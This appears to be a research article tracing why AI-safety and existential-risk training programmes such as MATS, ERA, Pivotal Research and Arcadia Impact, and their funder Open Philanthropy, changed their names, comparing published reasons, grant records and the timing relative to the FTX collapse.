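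The organizers remained concerned about catastrophe through these changes. In an account published after the program dropped the "SERI" prefix, utilistrutil and colleagues wrote that when the organizers chose mentors for summer 2023, they first considered how far the research might reduce "catastrophic risk from AI".

### The missing explanation

The October call gives the old name in brackets, without explaining the change, and then lists the mentors. The retrospective mentions the change just as briefly. In the comments on the October call, readers discussed the size of the stipend, and one calculated that scholars would earn 41 per cent less per week than the year before. The reason for the new name is undocumented, so any explanation has to start from what else was happening at the time.

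The end of the Stanford partnership would be enough to explain why MATS dropped "SERI" from its name, since keeping a former partner's name would have been misleading. It would also explain why SERI vanished from the grant descriptions. It may also have given the organizers a reason to form a charity, since BERI existed to help university groups and MATS no longer had an obvious link to a university.

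It is less clear why the partnership ended or who ended it. The program may have grown too large for SERI, a collaboration between professors and students, to oversee, particularly since the work took place in another city and another organization held the money. The trial produced 10 to 15 essays, while the summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars, chosen from 461 applicants, and its own paid staff. But this is a guess from the numbers, and Stanford or SERI may have had other reasons.

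The organizers may also have been glad to lose the words "existential risks", which were abbreviated in the prefix. Nothing they published suggests this, and they were relaxed about the change. They told applicants the programme's old name, kept using the old email domain, and stayed for the time being with a fiscal sponsor that had "Existential Risk" in its own name. The range of research in the summer cohort explains the ampersand and the shift from "alignment" to "AI safety", which the end of the partnership does not.

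### The leaders and effective altruism

Kidd has been open about his background in effective altruism. His EA Forum profile, *Ryan Kidd*, records that he organized the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, before receiving his doctorate there. It also lists him as co-director of "SERI MATS". In a comment on the forum, he wrote that the ideal applicant would be strongly motivated to work on alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk".

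His biography on the MATS website is aimed at a wider audience and leaves out the Queensland group. It spells out the name of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, for which he researched alignment, and says that he advises Pivotal Research, formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. Smith's biography covers his physics degree at Stanford and his work in education and operations but doesn't mention effective altruism, and his view of the movement is unclear.

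At least six other staff members mention effective altruism in their biographies on the same website. One was president of the effective altruism student group at Columbia University, another started groups in San Diego and Mountain View, and a third worked as a community builder in Boston. The head of operations writes that he became interested in the movement through conversations with his son. MATS also continued to recruit effective altruists after the name change. It posted the October 2023 call on their forum, where a reader replied that the programme was now on the "EA Opportunity Board".

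## What happened to the other programmes named after existential risk or effective altruism?

The Cambridge fellowship's organizers said they changed its name because they were tired of explaining which of several similar groups they were, and the Swiss fellowship's organizers said they no longer worked only in Switzerland. MATS's organizers never gave a reason for their new name. London EA Hub didn't give one either when it became Arcadia Impact, and it continued to support effective altruism groups. Initiatives at Stanford and Berkeley and a laboratory in Chicago still have "existential risk" in their names in 2026.

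### The Cambridge fellowship becomes ERA

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, Cambridge, founded CERI's summer fellowship during the pandemic. In *Announcing ERA* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, she said that a new non-profit project would run the fellowship from 2023. CERI, which she called a "meta organisation" because it had come to support so many projects, would concentrate on local ones, such as HackX.

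Besides the confusion over the -ERI names, ERA gave two reasons for the change. The organizers hoped to "reach a different subset of our target demographic", and they liked the short acronym and its "very positive connotations". They did not say which people CERI had failed to reach. It is very unlikely that they meant people who disliked the words "existential risk", since the announcement opened with ERA's full name, Existential Risk Alliance.

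One reader would have kept "Cambridge" in the organization's name for its prestige, and thought effective altruists tended to underrate prestige. The organizers replied that they had dropped it partly so that they could run a similar programme elsewhere, a reason they had left out of the announcement. They seem to have made little use of that freedom. The 2023 programme was the "ERA Cambridge Fellowship", and ERA (2026) invited applications for a "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship" that will run in the city from January to March 2027.

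The fellowship itself changed little at first. Rethink Priorities acted as ERA's fiscal sponsor and did much of its administration, while Shiralkar remained executive director. In summer 2023, ERA had research managers for AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and another for projects outside these fields. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), ERA chose 31 fellows that year from more than 600 applicants. The fellows' topics included climate tipping points and new designs for AI systems.

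Shiralkar also talked about extinction to people outside the movement. She told the college that people who think about global risks overlook the extreme cases, "where the entirety of humanity stands on the brink". She said even a small chance of this was reason enough for someone to work on it.

### ERA narrows to AI

ERA changed more in the first months of 2024 than it had when it left CERI. Late in 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) listed the Existential Risk Alliance among the projects it had sponsored that year. By early 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* described ERA as an independent non-profit. Around the same time, ERA (2024) invited applications for a summer fellowship on AI alone. It announced the new focus and called itself "formerly Existential Risks Alliance" in the same sentence, and suggested that people interested in other risks apply to the University of Chicago's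 fellowship.

At first the organizers gave only a brief reason, that AI was "an increasingly capable emerging technology". A former associate director of ERA, evidently Moritz von Knebel, pointed out in the comments that this had already been true in 2023, and asked why they had now given up every other subject.

An ERA organizer replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, many at ERA's partner institutes. ERA's office belonged to Meridian and also housed other AI safety projects, so mentors and research managers were easy to find. The organizer considered the success of former AI fellows even more important. Four of the six alumni whose stories ERA had published had gone on to do more work on AI safety. Newcomers seemed able to have an impact faster in AI than in established fields such as nuclear weapons or climate change.

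Von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, was proud of them but thought the comparison unfair. As he remembered it, the AI fellows were more senior than the others, and there were more of them. New AI jobs had also opened up much faster over the past year than jobs in nuclear or climate work. He found the argument about Cambridge odd, because its AI institutes had been there for years. By the same logic, he thought, being near the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was a reason for ERA to keep a broad range of subjects.

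A former research manager for climate change agreed with him. Only seven climate fellows had gone through the programme, five of them the previous summer, so there was little to compare. In one of the other non-AI subjects, three-quarters of the 2022 fellows now had jobs or offers of doctoral places in AI risk, roughly the same success rate as that year's AI fellows. The manager also valued the mix of subjects, and recalled that most of the events made possible by ERA's location in Cambridge were not about AI.

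However, the climate manager mostly accepted the argument that AI had many more openings for junior people, but questioned how much difference ERA made to them. Some of the AI fellows would have found such jobs anyway, as a few rejected applicants had done, whereas a climate researcher with no background in existential risk might never have entered the field without the fellowship.

The growth in AI jobs is the most convincing of these reasons, partly because it was recent, whereas Cambridge had long been strong in AI. It doesn't explain the change of name, however. ERA did not say why it had stopped spelling out the acronym, but the change of subject may have been the reason, since "Existential Risk Alliance" would have suggested that the fellowship still covered pandemics and nuclear war. Von Knebel found "something interesting" in such a pivot by an organization that used to have that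 name.

### From "existential catastrophe" to "frontier AI"

ERA changed the wording of its aims in stages, after it had left CERI. In its call for the 2023 fellowship, it still wanted to reduce the probability of "an existential catastrophe". Its full name was in use until at least 26 December 2023, when Will Aldred, an editor of the EA Forum's reference pages, used it in his revision of the forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* page. ERA dropped "existential" from both its name and its stated aim in 2024.

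| Date | Name in use | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) | To reduce "the probability of an existential catastrophe" |
| 2024 | ERA | To understand and mitigate "risks in an ERA of transformative artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | ERA | To "mitigate catastrophic risks from frontier AI" |
| August 2026 | ERA | To mitigate "risks from frontier AI" |

"Transformative" AI would change society deeply, and "frontier" AI means the most advanced systems at any given time. The 2024 wording turned the acronym into an ordinary English word, and ERA has kept the pun. C2D3's *ERA*, a 2026 notice from a data science centre at the university, advertised the fellowship as "Building talent for an ERA of AI safety & Governance research". Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* calls the grantee the "Existential Risk Alliance (now ERA)",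 as if the acronym were a new name. A Canadian youth website still listed ERA's summer 2026 fellowship under its full old name.

ERA remained concerned about the worst outcomes, although its later wording sounds milder. In August 2026 its website listed the uncontrolled emergence of artificial general intelligence among the dangers it hoped to prevent, and for the 2027 fellowship it invited research on "catastrophic AI risk mitigation". The wording changed mostly because the other subjects were dropped. One of these has partly returned, as ERA planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity for summer 2026.

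Shiralkar remained through all of this while other staff changed, and in late 2024 ERA listed her as founder. Two of the newer staff on the list, associate director Robert Harling and research manager Richard Moulange, had ties to Meridian, whose board Moulange later joined. Both Cambridge organizations had dropped their old names by then, but they still shared people and an office.

### CHERI becomes Pivotal Research

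CHERI held its last fellowship under that name in Geneva in summer 2023. CHERI (2023) particularly wanted fellows interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organizations in the field. The next fellowship was in London, and by then CHERI was called Pivotal.

Pivotal Research (2024) gave one reason for the new name, that its work was "no longer being confined to projects in Switzerland". This explains why it dropped "Swiss" but not why it dropped "Existential Risk". The organizers may have wanted a completely new name, or one unlike the other -ERIs, but they did not say so.

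The organizers did not object to the idea behind the phrase. When co-director Tobias Häberli rewrote the EA Forum page about Pivotal that April, he mentioned support for people who wanted to reduce "existential threats". The announcement used "global catastrophic risks", but CHERI had already used that term to describe its work.

A reader asked why the fellowship had moved to London, which already had plenty of similar projects, when programmes in mainland Europe were rarer. The reader thought London would make it easier to meet people but harder for Pivotal to stand out. One of the organizers replied that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organization, mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. The organizer added that fellowships had proved a poor way to build a new centre for the field, since they ran for one season and the fellows then left.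 Access to mentors mattered less, because most mentors and fellows would meet online anyway.

The London fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also housed BlueDot Impact and the extension phase of MATS, so by summer 2024 three of the renamed programmes were in the same building. Like BlueDot, Pivotal had chosen a name that another project was already using, in this case the Pivotal contest. If its organizers wanted to avoid confusion, as ERA's did, they only partly succeeded.

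The leadership changed at the same time as the name. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's director, became an adviser. Häberli, its programme director, moved up to lead Pivotal with Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research the previous summer at ERA, another fellowship that had recently changed its name.

The announcement did not mention Effective Altruism Switzerland, CHERI's original parent body, and it is uncertain when the two separated. The EA Forum text that Häberli replaced called CHERI a project of EA Switzerland, but it relied on a 2021 web page and may have been years out of date by then. Open Philanthropy's grant records don't reliably show a recipient's legal status. They list CHERI itself as the recipient of its 2023 grants, which might mean that CHERI had already left EA Switzerland, but they also list the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) as the recipient of a grant for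 its 2023 fellowship, at a time when Rethink Priorities was ERA's fiscal sponsor.

In 2024 Häberli described Pivotal as "an organization" and not as anyone's project. CHERI most likely separated from EA Switzerland before or around the time it took the new name, but no known document gives a date. The organization probably stayed in Switzerland for a while, as its organizer had said, because Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records that year's grant in Swiss francs.

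Pivotal kept the same subjects when it changed its name from CHERI. Early in 2024, CHERI advertised for research managers in biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety. A few months later, Pivotal offered its first fellows the same three subjects.

Pivotal then focused more on AI. In its call for the summer 2026 fellowship, it said the programme aimed to increase the number of talented people working to make AI go well. A later call, posted by Tobias H, presumably Häberli, began by warning that advanced AI "could go badly wrong for humanity". Biosecurity now has its own programme, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, whose first run Pivotal scheduled for August 2026. Both Pivotal and ERA have made AI their main subject and moved biosecurity to a separate fellowship.

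### London EA Hub becomes Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact mentioned its new name at the start of a post about its work in early 2024 but did not explain the change. The post mainly advertised two jobs, head of AI safety and head of groups. The head of groups would support the effective altruism groups at four London universities (Imperial, UCL, King's and LSE). Arcadia called London the world's largest centre of effective altruism and complained that the city's student groups had never had enough organizers. It probably did not change its name to get away from the movement, since it was hiring someone to help the movement grow.

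Over the previous year, more than 200 students had applied to the groups' reading groups. Arcadia supported the groups' organizers with advice, retreats and joint events. It also ran a shared office in central London, which 191 people, including guests, had used since the office moved in May 2023. The office was still called the "LEAH Coworking Space", which kept the letters "EA" after the organization had dropped them from its own name.

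Joe Hardie, co-director of Arcadia, described its origins in an interview with Gergő Gaspar, who writes a blog about building fields such as AI safety. Hardie had started an effective altruism group at the University of Sussex when he was new to the movement. There he met people who wanted to do this kind of work full-time after graduating, and Open Philanthropy was then offering to pay for it. They decided to work in London because its universities had many talented students and little support for them. An office that UCL's effective altruism group had started became the LEAH space.

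By the time of the interview, probably in 2025, Arcadia was doing much more on AI safety. Its research programme, LASR Labs, had received about 500 applications for its latest round, and its network of engineers had helped the British government's AI Security Institute with software for testing AI systems. Another project trained students for careers in AI governance. Arcadia had also begun to recruit more experienced professionals. Hardie attributed this to ChatGPT and similar products making AI's abilities obvious to people who had paid little attention before, a reason unrelated to the name.

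Arcadia still supported other effective altruist causes. Its part-time research groups for students covered animal welfare, global health, biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety, and took about 40 people in one round. One project was about alternative proteins in China and Southeast Asia, a kind of subject BlueDot no longer taught. Arcadia also helped with an introductory fellowship on effective altruism at London's universities. Its growth in AI came from newer programmes, as Safe AI London, which the new head of AI safety was supposed to lead, had shrunk to little more than a website and a newsletter.

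Gaspar, who worked from the LEAH office, thought it felt "a bit more EA" than LISA. He was speaking as a member of the movement to someone he expected to take this as a compliment, so we can't tell from this conversation alone how Arcadia presented itself to strangers. *Arcadia Impact*, its 2026 profile on the general charity jobs website Idealist, is better evidence. There, Arcadia told job-seekers that its work was "inspired by that of the effective altruism movement" and gave the movement's usual criteria for choosing problems, which are that they should be large, neglected and solvable. Anyone who read the profile would learn about the connection, although the name no longer revealed it.

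### The bodies that kept "existential risk"

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) kept its name after its connection with MATS ended in 2023. Its website advertises a 2026 symposium subtitled "Emerging Technologies & Existential Risk" and the proceedings of its 2023 conference. SERI grew out of a university course, and its conferences still treat existential risk as an academic subject. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has used the phrase even longer. According to Physics Today, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012, before any of the student initiatives existed.

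BERI, the charity that once managed MATS's money, has also kept its name, although its website mostly uses the acronym. Andrew Critch founded it, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum. In 2026 BERI described its focus as "existential risk reduction and AI safety", under the broader aim of helping civilization survive and flourish. Its staff all work remotely, so "Existential Risk" now describes it more accurately than "Berkeley" does. CHERI changed its name because its work had spread beyond Switzerland, but BERI evidently saw no need to change its own when its staff stopped sharing an office in Berkeley.

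The University of Chicago's laboratory, XLab, is the most useful comparison because it also recruits students for summer research. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave it a grant. The institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) describes XLab's plans for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and a summer programme, which the university hoped would lead to a minor in "Existential Risk Studies". The phrase suited a degree subject because it covered nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI.

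XLab has since also moved towards AI. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) states that the fellowship supported projects in "AI and other existential risk areas", and that Good Ventures had made the grant to help address risks from transformative AI. A forum post about the 2026 fellowship was called *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, but its author was recruiting for another fellowship there and did not run the summer programme, so the title may not reflect the organizers' choice of words. The organizers continued to advertise the programme under the full name of the Existential Risk Laboratory, two years after ERA had stopped spelling out its own name.

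## Did the funders change along with the names?

The main funder stayed the same. Open Philanthropy supported BlueDot, ERA, MATS, Arcadia and Pivotal both before and after they changed their names. Meanwhile, it removed "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from the name of the team behind many of these grants, and in November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. BlueDot's more recent funding is harder to trace. It has raised about $40 million more than the total of Coefficient Giving's known grants to it, and its website does not name the donors.

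### The grants before and after each new name

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as the outside grantmaking staff of Good Ventures, investigating projects and recommending grants. Both organizations published descriptions of the grants. The table compares the last known grant before each name change with the first known grant after it. This comparison shows whether one funder stayed, but it doesn't cover any other donors the programmes had.

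| Programme | New name in use | Last known grant before | First known grant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | December 2022 | June 2022 | June 2023: £300,000 ($388,890) |
| ERA | December 2022 | March 2022 | January 2023: £661,720 ($822,620), as revised in April 2025 |
| MATS | Between June and October 2023 | June 2023: $1,669,782 | November 2023: $3,373,999 |
| Arcadia Impact | November 2023 | November 2022: $445,000 | Undated: £318,410 ($405,254) |
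| Pivotal Research | By April 2024 | May 2023: $286,500 | For summer 2024: CHF 354,860 ($395,608) |

For BlueDot and ERA, the comparison shows only that support continued, because Open Philanthropy gives the months of the 2022 grants but not the amounts. It describes ERA's 2023 grant as following support for "the previous iteration of this fellowship (under a different name)", so it regarded the CERI and ERA fellowships as the same programme. The date of BlueDot's £300,000 grant comes from *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* on Longterm Wiki, which republishes grant records. Open Philanthropy's next entry for BlueDot dates its previous support to July 2023, a month later than Longterm Wiki does.

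MATS was not yet its own charity, so these figures combine payments to two organizations, BERI and AI Safety Support. For the last cohort to start under the old name, BERI received $428,942 (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0*) and AI Safety Support received $1,240,840, according to Open Philanthropy. In November 2023, BERI received $2,641,368 (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*) and AI Safety Support received $732,631 (Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)*), so the total doubled within five months. Part of the increase made up for a drop in the summer, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,047,268 for the previous winter's cohort. The first grants to MATS Research itself, in 2024, came to $3,382,029, according to Open Philanthropy.

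MATS kept its funder but seems to have moved from one department's budget towards another's. About three-quarters of the June 2023 money came under the funder's work on building a community of people concerned with catastrophic risk, and the rest under its programme on risks from advanced AI. All of the November money came under the AI programme.

Pivotal's first grant under its new name was 38 per cent larger in dollars than the Swiss initiative's last, while Arcadia's first was 9 per cent smaller than the last under its old name. Both differences are hard to interpret without knowing how many months each grant covered. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further £663,000 (about $836,507) for Pivotal's fellowships.

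Arcadia's grants also had slightly different purposes. According to Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub — EA Organizing in London*, the earlier one supported effective altruism groups at four universities and a shared office for people working on projects related to effective altruism. The later one supported "effective altruism and AI safety groups" at the same universities, and Open Philanthropy no longer specified who the office was for. Open Philanthropy gave no award date for the later grant but used only the name Arcadia Impact, which suggests that it made the grant after the name change.

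### Amounts that later changed

Open Philanthropy revised some of its figures after publishing them. It first announced a two-year grant to BlueDot of £3,867,018, or about $4,977,548. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* dates this grant to August 2024 and lists it at $2,468,511, almost exactly half the original amount, with a note that the figure changed in February 2025. In 2025, BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25,649,888, according to Good Ventures. Perhaps the funder cancelled the second year of the 2024 grant because the 2025 grant would cover it, but the note doesn't give a reason.

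The revision to ERA's grant for its 2024 fellowship matters more for the comparison. Good Ventures lists £809,000, or about $1,015,101, awarded in January 2024. In another version, Open Philanthropy kept the £809,000 but converted it to only $832,814. That implies an exchange rate of $1.03 to the pound, compared with $1.25 in the first version. Most likely someone corrected the dollar amount and forgot to update the pounds, in which case ERA received about £664,000. ERA's funding rose by almost a quarter when it narrowed its fellowship to AI if the original figure is right, but hardly changed if the corrected one is.

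### The funder renames its own team

Many of these grants came from an Open Philanthropy team called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". By 29 September 2023, the team had been renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A recruitment post from that day, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023), used the new name and gave the old one in a footnote. "Capacity building" here means increasing the number of people who work on a problem. In a forum comment that November, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) listed the change as an example of a shift he had noticed over roughly six months.

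If Barnes's timing is right, BlueDot and ERA can't have been following their funder's example, because they had announced their names the previous December. MATS dropped "SERI" at about the same time as the team changed its name. The London, Swiss and Cambridge organizations changed theirs afterwards and could have followed the team's example, although none mentioned it as a reason.

In October, Barnes had asked Open Philanthropy about the change in a public question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, *AMA* (Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, replied that people did not need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI or biology. She said Open Philanthropy had chosen the new name from a few contenders after a survey, and that it implied no particular change of strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grantmaking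 on AI governance, added that "global catastrophic risks" was the original name for this part of the organization and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018.

Barnes had asked only about the move away from "longtermism", which affected a whole division of Open Philanthropy, so the answers don't explain why one team in that division also dropped "effective altruism". In a reply, Claire Zabel, who led the team, reminded Barnes that she had separately argued that people doing outreach on these risks were using both terms too much.

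The team kept funding effective altruism after changing its own name. In the September 2023 post, it sought staff to make grants for "EA community building" and university groups, as well as for AI safety. In May 2024, it gave $990,000 towards the Centre for Effective Altruism's costs of separating from Effective Ventures, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)*. That grant makes it unlikely that the team wanted to cut its ties with the movement.

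In April 2024, the team also granted Rethink Priorities $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. By then the funder had already renamed the team, and most of the training programmes had changed their names too, so the experiments could not have guided those changes.

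The team's leader changed a few months after its name did. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that Zabel was stepping down after more than five years and had been looking for a chance to do so for the past year. It promoted Eli Rose, who had been on the team since 2020, to replace Zabel.

The team's stated aim that spring was to get more people working to prevent catastrophes that "could endanger billions of people", with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gave the team's total as more than 1,080 grants worth over $350 million. By 2025, Open Philanthropy reported 1,270 grants worth $440 million. Both totals appear to include grants made before the name change, because the funder moved its old grants into the new category.

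### One Swiss grant with two descriptions

The labels also changed in descriptions of individual grants. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $286,500 for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's summer fellowship, the last support it is known to have given before the initiative became Pivotal. Good Ventures lists the grant under Open Philanthropy's work on "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's own website listed it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The two descriptions are otherwise nearly identical, with the same recipient, amount and purpose.

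Cambridge Effective Altruism, now Meridian, received £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme that paired students with experienced supervisors. Again, Good Ventures' description of the grant refers to the "EA community", while Open Philanthropy's refers to people focused on catastrophic risk.

The Good Ventures wording is probably older, since it matches the team's old name. Both descriptions of the Swiss grant add "now Pivotal Research", so both organizations must have edited or published their text after that name came into use, about a year after the grant. Good Ventures may have updated only the recipient's name, or it may have copied the description before Open Philanthropy reworded it.

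In some cases the new category fits badly. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Debate Championship — General Support* describes a $5,915 grant for an online student debating competition held in October 2020. The winning team could give away part of the money and chose the Against Malaria Foundation. Open Philanthropy later filed the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, although the text still described its purpose as growing a community of people who research "humanity's long-run future".

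Because of these edits, the descriptions are limited evidence of the funder's thinking when it made a grant. For example, the description of BlueDot's 2023 grant refers to catastrophic risk, but the team may still have been using its old name that June. The amounts and recipients are better evidence, though they are occasionally revised too.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy announced its own new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025. Its director of communications explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it now worked with many donors, but outsiders still equated it with Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organizations. "Open" had partly referred to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the organization could not keep up as it grew.

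The funder's leadership team discussed the name in February 2025 and hired a naming agency, which proposed "Coefficient Giving". A coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, "co" suggests collaboration, and "efficient" refers to the funder's interest in cost-effectiveness.

The organization did not give distance from effective altruism as a reason, and neither this account nor the accompanying essay by the chief executive, Alexander Berger, mentions the movement. The closest they come is a wish for a website that would make sense to "readers less steeped in our way of thinking", which is a complaint about clarity. The organization may have had other, unpublished reasons, but people's confusion about its old name would be enough to justify a new one. Aaron Gertler told effective altruists that some journalists had thought his employer was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees had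 confused it with the Open Society Foundations.

In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Gertler (2025) answered "Nope" to the question of whether the organization's relationship with effective altruism would change, and said it would continue to fund groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organization split its capacity-building team's work between two new funds, one for AI and one for other work on catastrophic risks, but kept the same staff, structure and projects. Longterm Wiki's copy of the second fund's page still lists projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement" among those the fund supports.

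The funds are a bigger change than the name because outside donors can now support one cause without supporting the rest. Gertler accepted that this might shift money away from the mix his organization would have chosen. According to Berger's essay (Coefficient Giving, 2025), donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organization in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Berger emphasized the funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth, so these donors may have given little or nothing to AI safety training.

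### BlueDot's $71 million

BlueDot Impact is the programme most likely to have found large new funders, but it has not named any. It reports that it raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. These figures roughly match the grants of $4,977,548 and $25,649,888 that Open Philanthropy announced, so nearly all of that money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy.

BlueDot Impact gave its total funding as $35 million in an earlier summary on its website. The known Open Philanthropy grants from 2023 to 2025 add up to $28.5 million, or $31 million if the 2024 grant counts at its original value. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided at least four-fifths of the total, not counting its 2022 support.

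BlueDot later raised its total to $71 million. The extra $36 million could have come from new donors, another large grant from Coefficient Giving, or both. BlueDot may also pass some of it on, as it has awarded $12.6 million in grants of its own.

The two organizations still work closely together. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications for its career grants jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, but make the final decisions itself. This collaboration makes a further grant to BlueDot plausible but is not evidence of one.

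The evidence of outside money is clearer for AI safety research than for training. The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project's backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Its funding had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Graduates of training programmes such as MATS may benefit from this money, but the project funds alignment research, not the programmes themselves.

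### Funding and independence

The grants show that the programmes did not change their names because they were leaving their old funder. Open Philanthropy probably did not require the changes either. The University of Chicago's laboratory kept "existential risk" in its name and still received a grant in 2025, and the Centre for Effective Altruism kept its name and received far more than some of the renamed programmes.

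However, a funder can have influence without setting conditions. Organizers who depend on one grantmaker may notice the words it uses and adopt them before anyone asks. The grant records can't show whether this happened. None of the organizers' published explanations mentions advice from Open Philanthropy about a name, and Erwan was already looking for a name in 2021, when the funder's own team still had "effective altruism" in its title.

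The records are also a poor guide to how much freedom a programme had in its daily work. BlueDot's grants were for general support, which usually lets an organization decide how to spend the money, and the latest covers three years. MATS received early grants for particular cohorts and still depended on the same funder after it became a charity. Even a programme that chooses its own curriculum, staff and name may have to close if its main grant ends.

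A grant also doesn't show what its recipients believe. Coefficient Giving funds malaria vaccine trials and campaigns to build more housing, and many of the people working on those projects presumably have no interest in effective altruism. Its support for a training programme shows that its grantmakers expect the programme to reduce catastrophic risks, but the participants and teachers may have different reasons for being there.

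## Were the old names dropped because they had become a liability?

The collapse of FTX did not set off the name changes. BlueDot's founders were looking for a name more than a year earlier, and the charity at the centre of effective altruism removed that phrase from its legal name eleven weeks earlier. The collapse may have influenced the later changes in London and Cambridge, but the organizers gave no reason for them, and there is no direct evidence that it did. Since early 2022, some effective altruists had also been arguing, for reasons unrelated to FTX, that the movement's vocabulary was a poor way to interest people in preventing extinction.

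### Four explanations

The obvious explanation is that the FTX scandal made "effective altruism" an embarrassment. If so, one would expect organizers to have started looking for new names after November 2022. One would also expect them to have dropped "effective altruism" sooner than "existential risk", which people associated less closely with Bankman-Fried, and to have said less about their ties to the movement.

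Organizers who wanted to recruit beyond the movement, by contrast, would have chosen a name that suited outsiders but kept advertising to effective altruists, who still made good applicants. They could have wanted this at any time, without being ashamed of anything, because a machine learning student who has never heard of effective altruism may assume that a course with the phrase in its name is for members.

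If the problem were confusion between similar names, organizations would change their names wherever they overlapped, whatever the words meant. ERA's complaint about the various -ERIs is the clearest example. An organizer with this problem would want a name that looked different from the old one but would have no reason to avoid "existential risk", and ERA at first kept that phrase.

Some names also become inaccurate when a project leaves its parent organization, loses a partner or starts working in another country. The new name should then appear at about the same time as the change, as it did when MATS lost its Stanford partner.

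These explanations can overlap. A project leaving its parent organization needs a new name anyway, and its organizers may take the chance to avoid a phrase they find awkward.

### Names that changed before FTX collapsed

Erwan wrote under BlueDot Impact's launch post that his search for a name began in summer 2021, and that by August 2022 his team was discussing "BlueDot" with the other project of that name. FTX's charitable fund was then still a prominent supporter of effective altruist causes. Erwan may have had other objections to the older names, but he was not reacting to FTX's later, unexpected bankruptcy.

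The Centre for Effective Altruism's name change is better documented. Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)* shows that the charity took that name on 25 August 2022. According to *CEA Disambiguation*, a short explanation written for effective altruists, "CEA" could mean either the whole charity or one of its teams. Effective altruists in Oxford created the charity in 2011 as a legal home for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. It later began to run conferences, support local groups and manage the EA Forum, and people called the team that did this work "CEA" too.

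The board changed the charity's name "to avoid confusion", according to a statement quoted in the forum post *Can someone clarify whether I'm interpreting this paragraph correctly?*. Giving What We Can told donors in its *Announcement* (2022) that the new name reflected the growing number of projects within the charity, and that Giving What We Can's own brand and mission would stay the same.

The board removed the phrase "effective altruism" from the legal paperwork, but the team that ran the conferences was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism. If the board had wanted to hide the phrase, it would have removed it from the website instead.

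The Effective Altruism Foundation had coordinated effective altruists in German-speaking countries and also had a research group, the Foundational Research Institute. In March 2020, it renamed the group the Center on Long-Term Risk and stopped using "Effective Altruism Foundation" in public. It kept that name for its legal entities to save work, and apparently wasn't trying to hide anything.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that it had handed its community work to others in 2018 and now concentrated on preventing "astronomical suffering", meaning suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. The foundation's name no longer described this work, and after its move to London people could easily mistake the organization for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff also found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and rather grand for a small group, and British law restricts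 use of the word "institute".

The staff considered more than 600 new names and wanted one that academics would respect. They left out "suffering", although it was their main concern, because people outside the movement tended to associate the word with charity work or activism on present-day problems. Every explanation except scandal applies to this change, because the organization's work had changed, its name was too similar to another, and it wanted outsiders to understand it.

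One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's forum post recalled a suggestion that effective altruism and longtermism should have separate identities, so that each could attract newcomers on its own. Another asked whether the name change was the start of a "soon confusing EA org renaming trend".

| Date | Change | Words dropped | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
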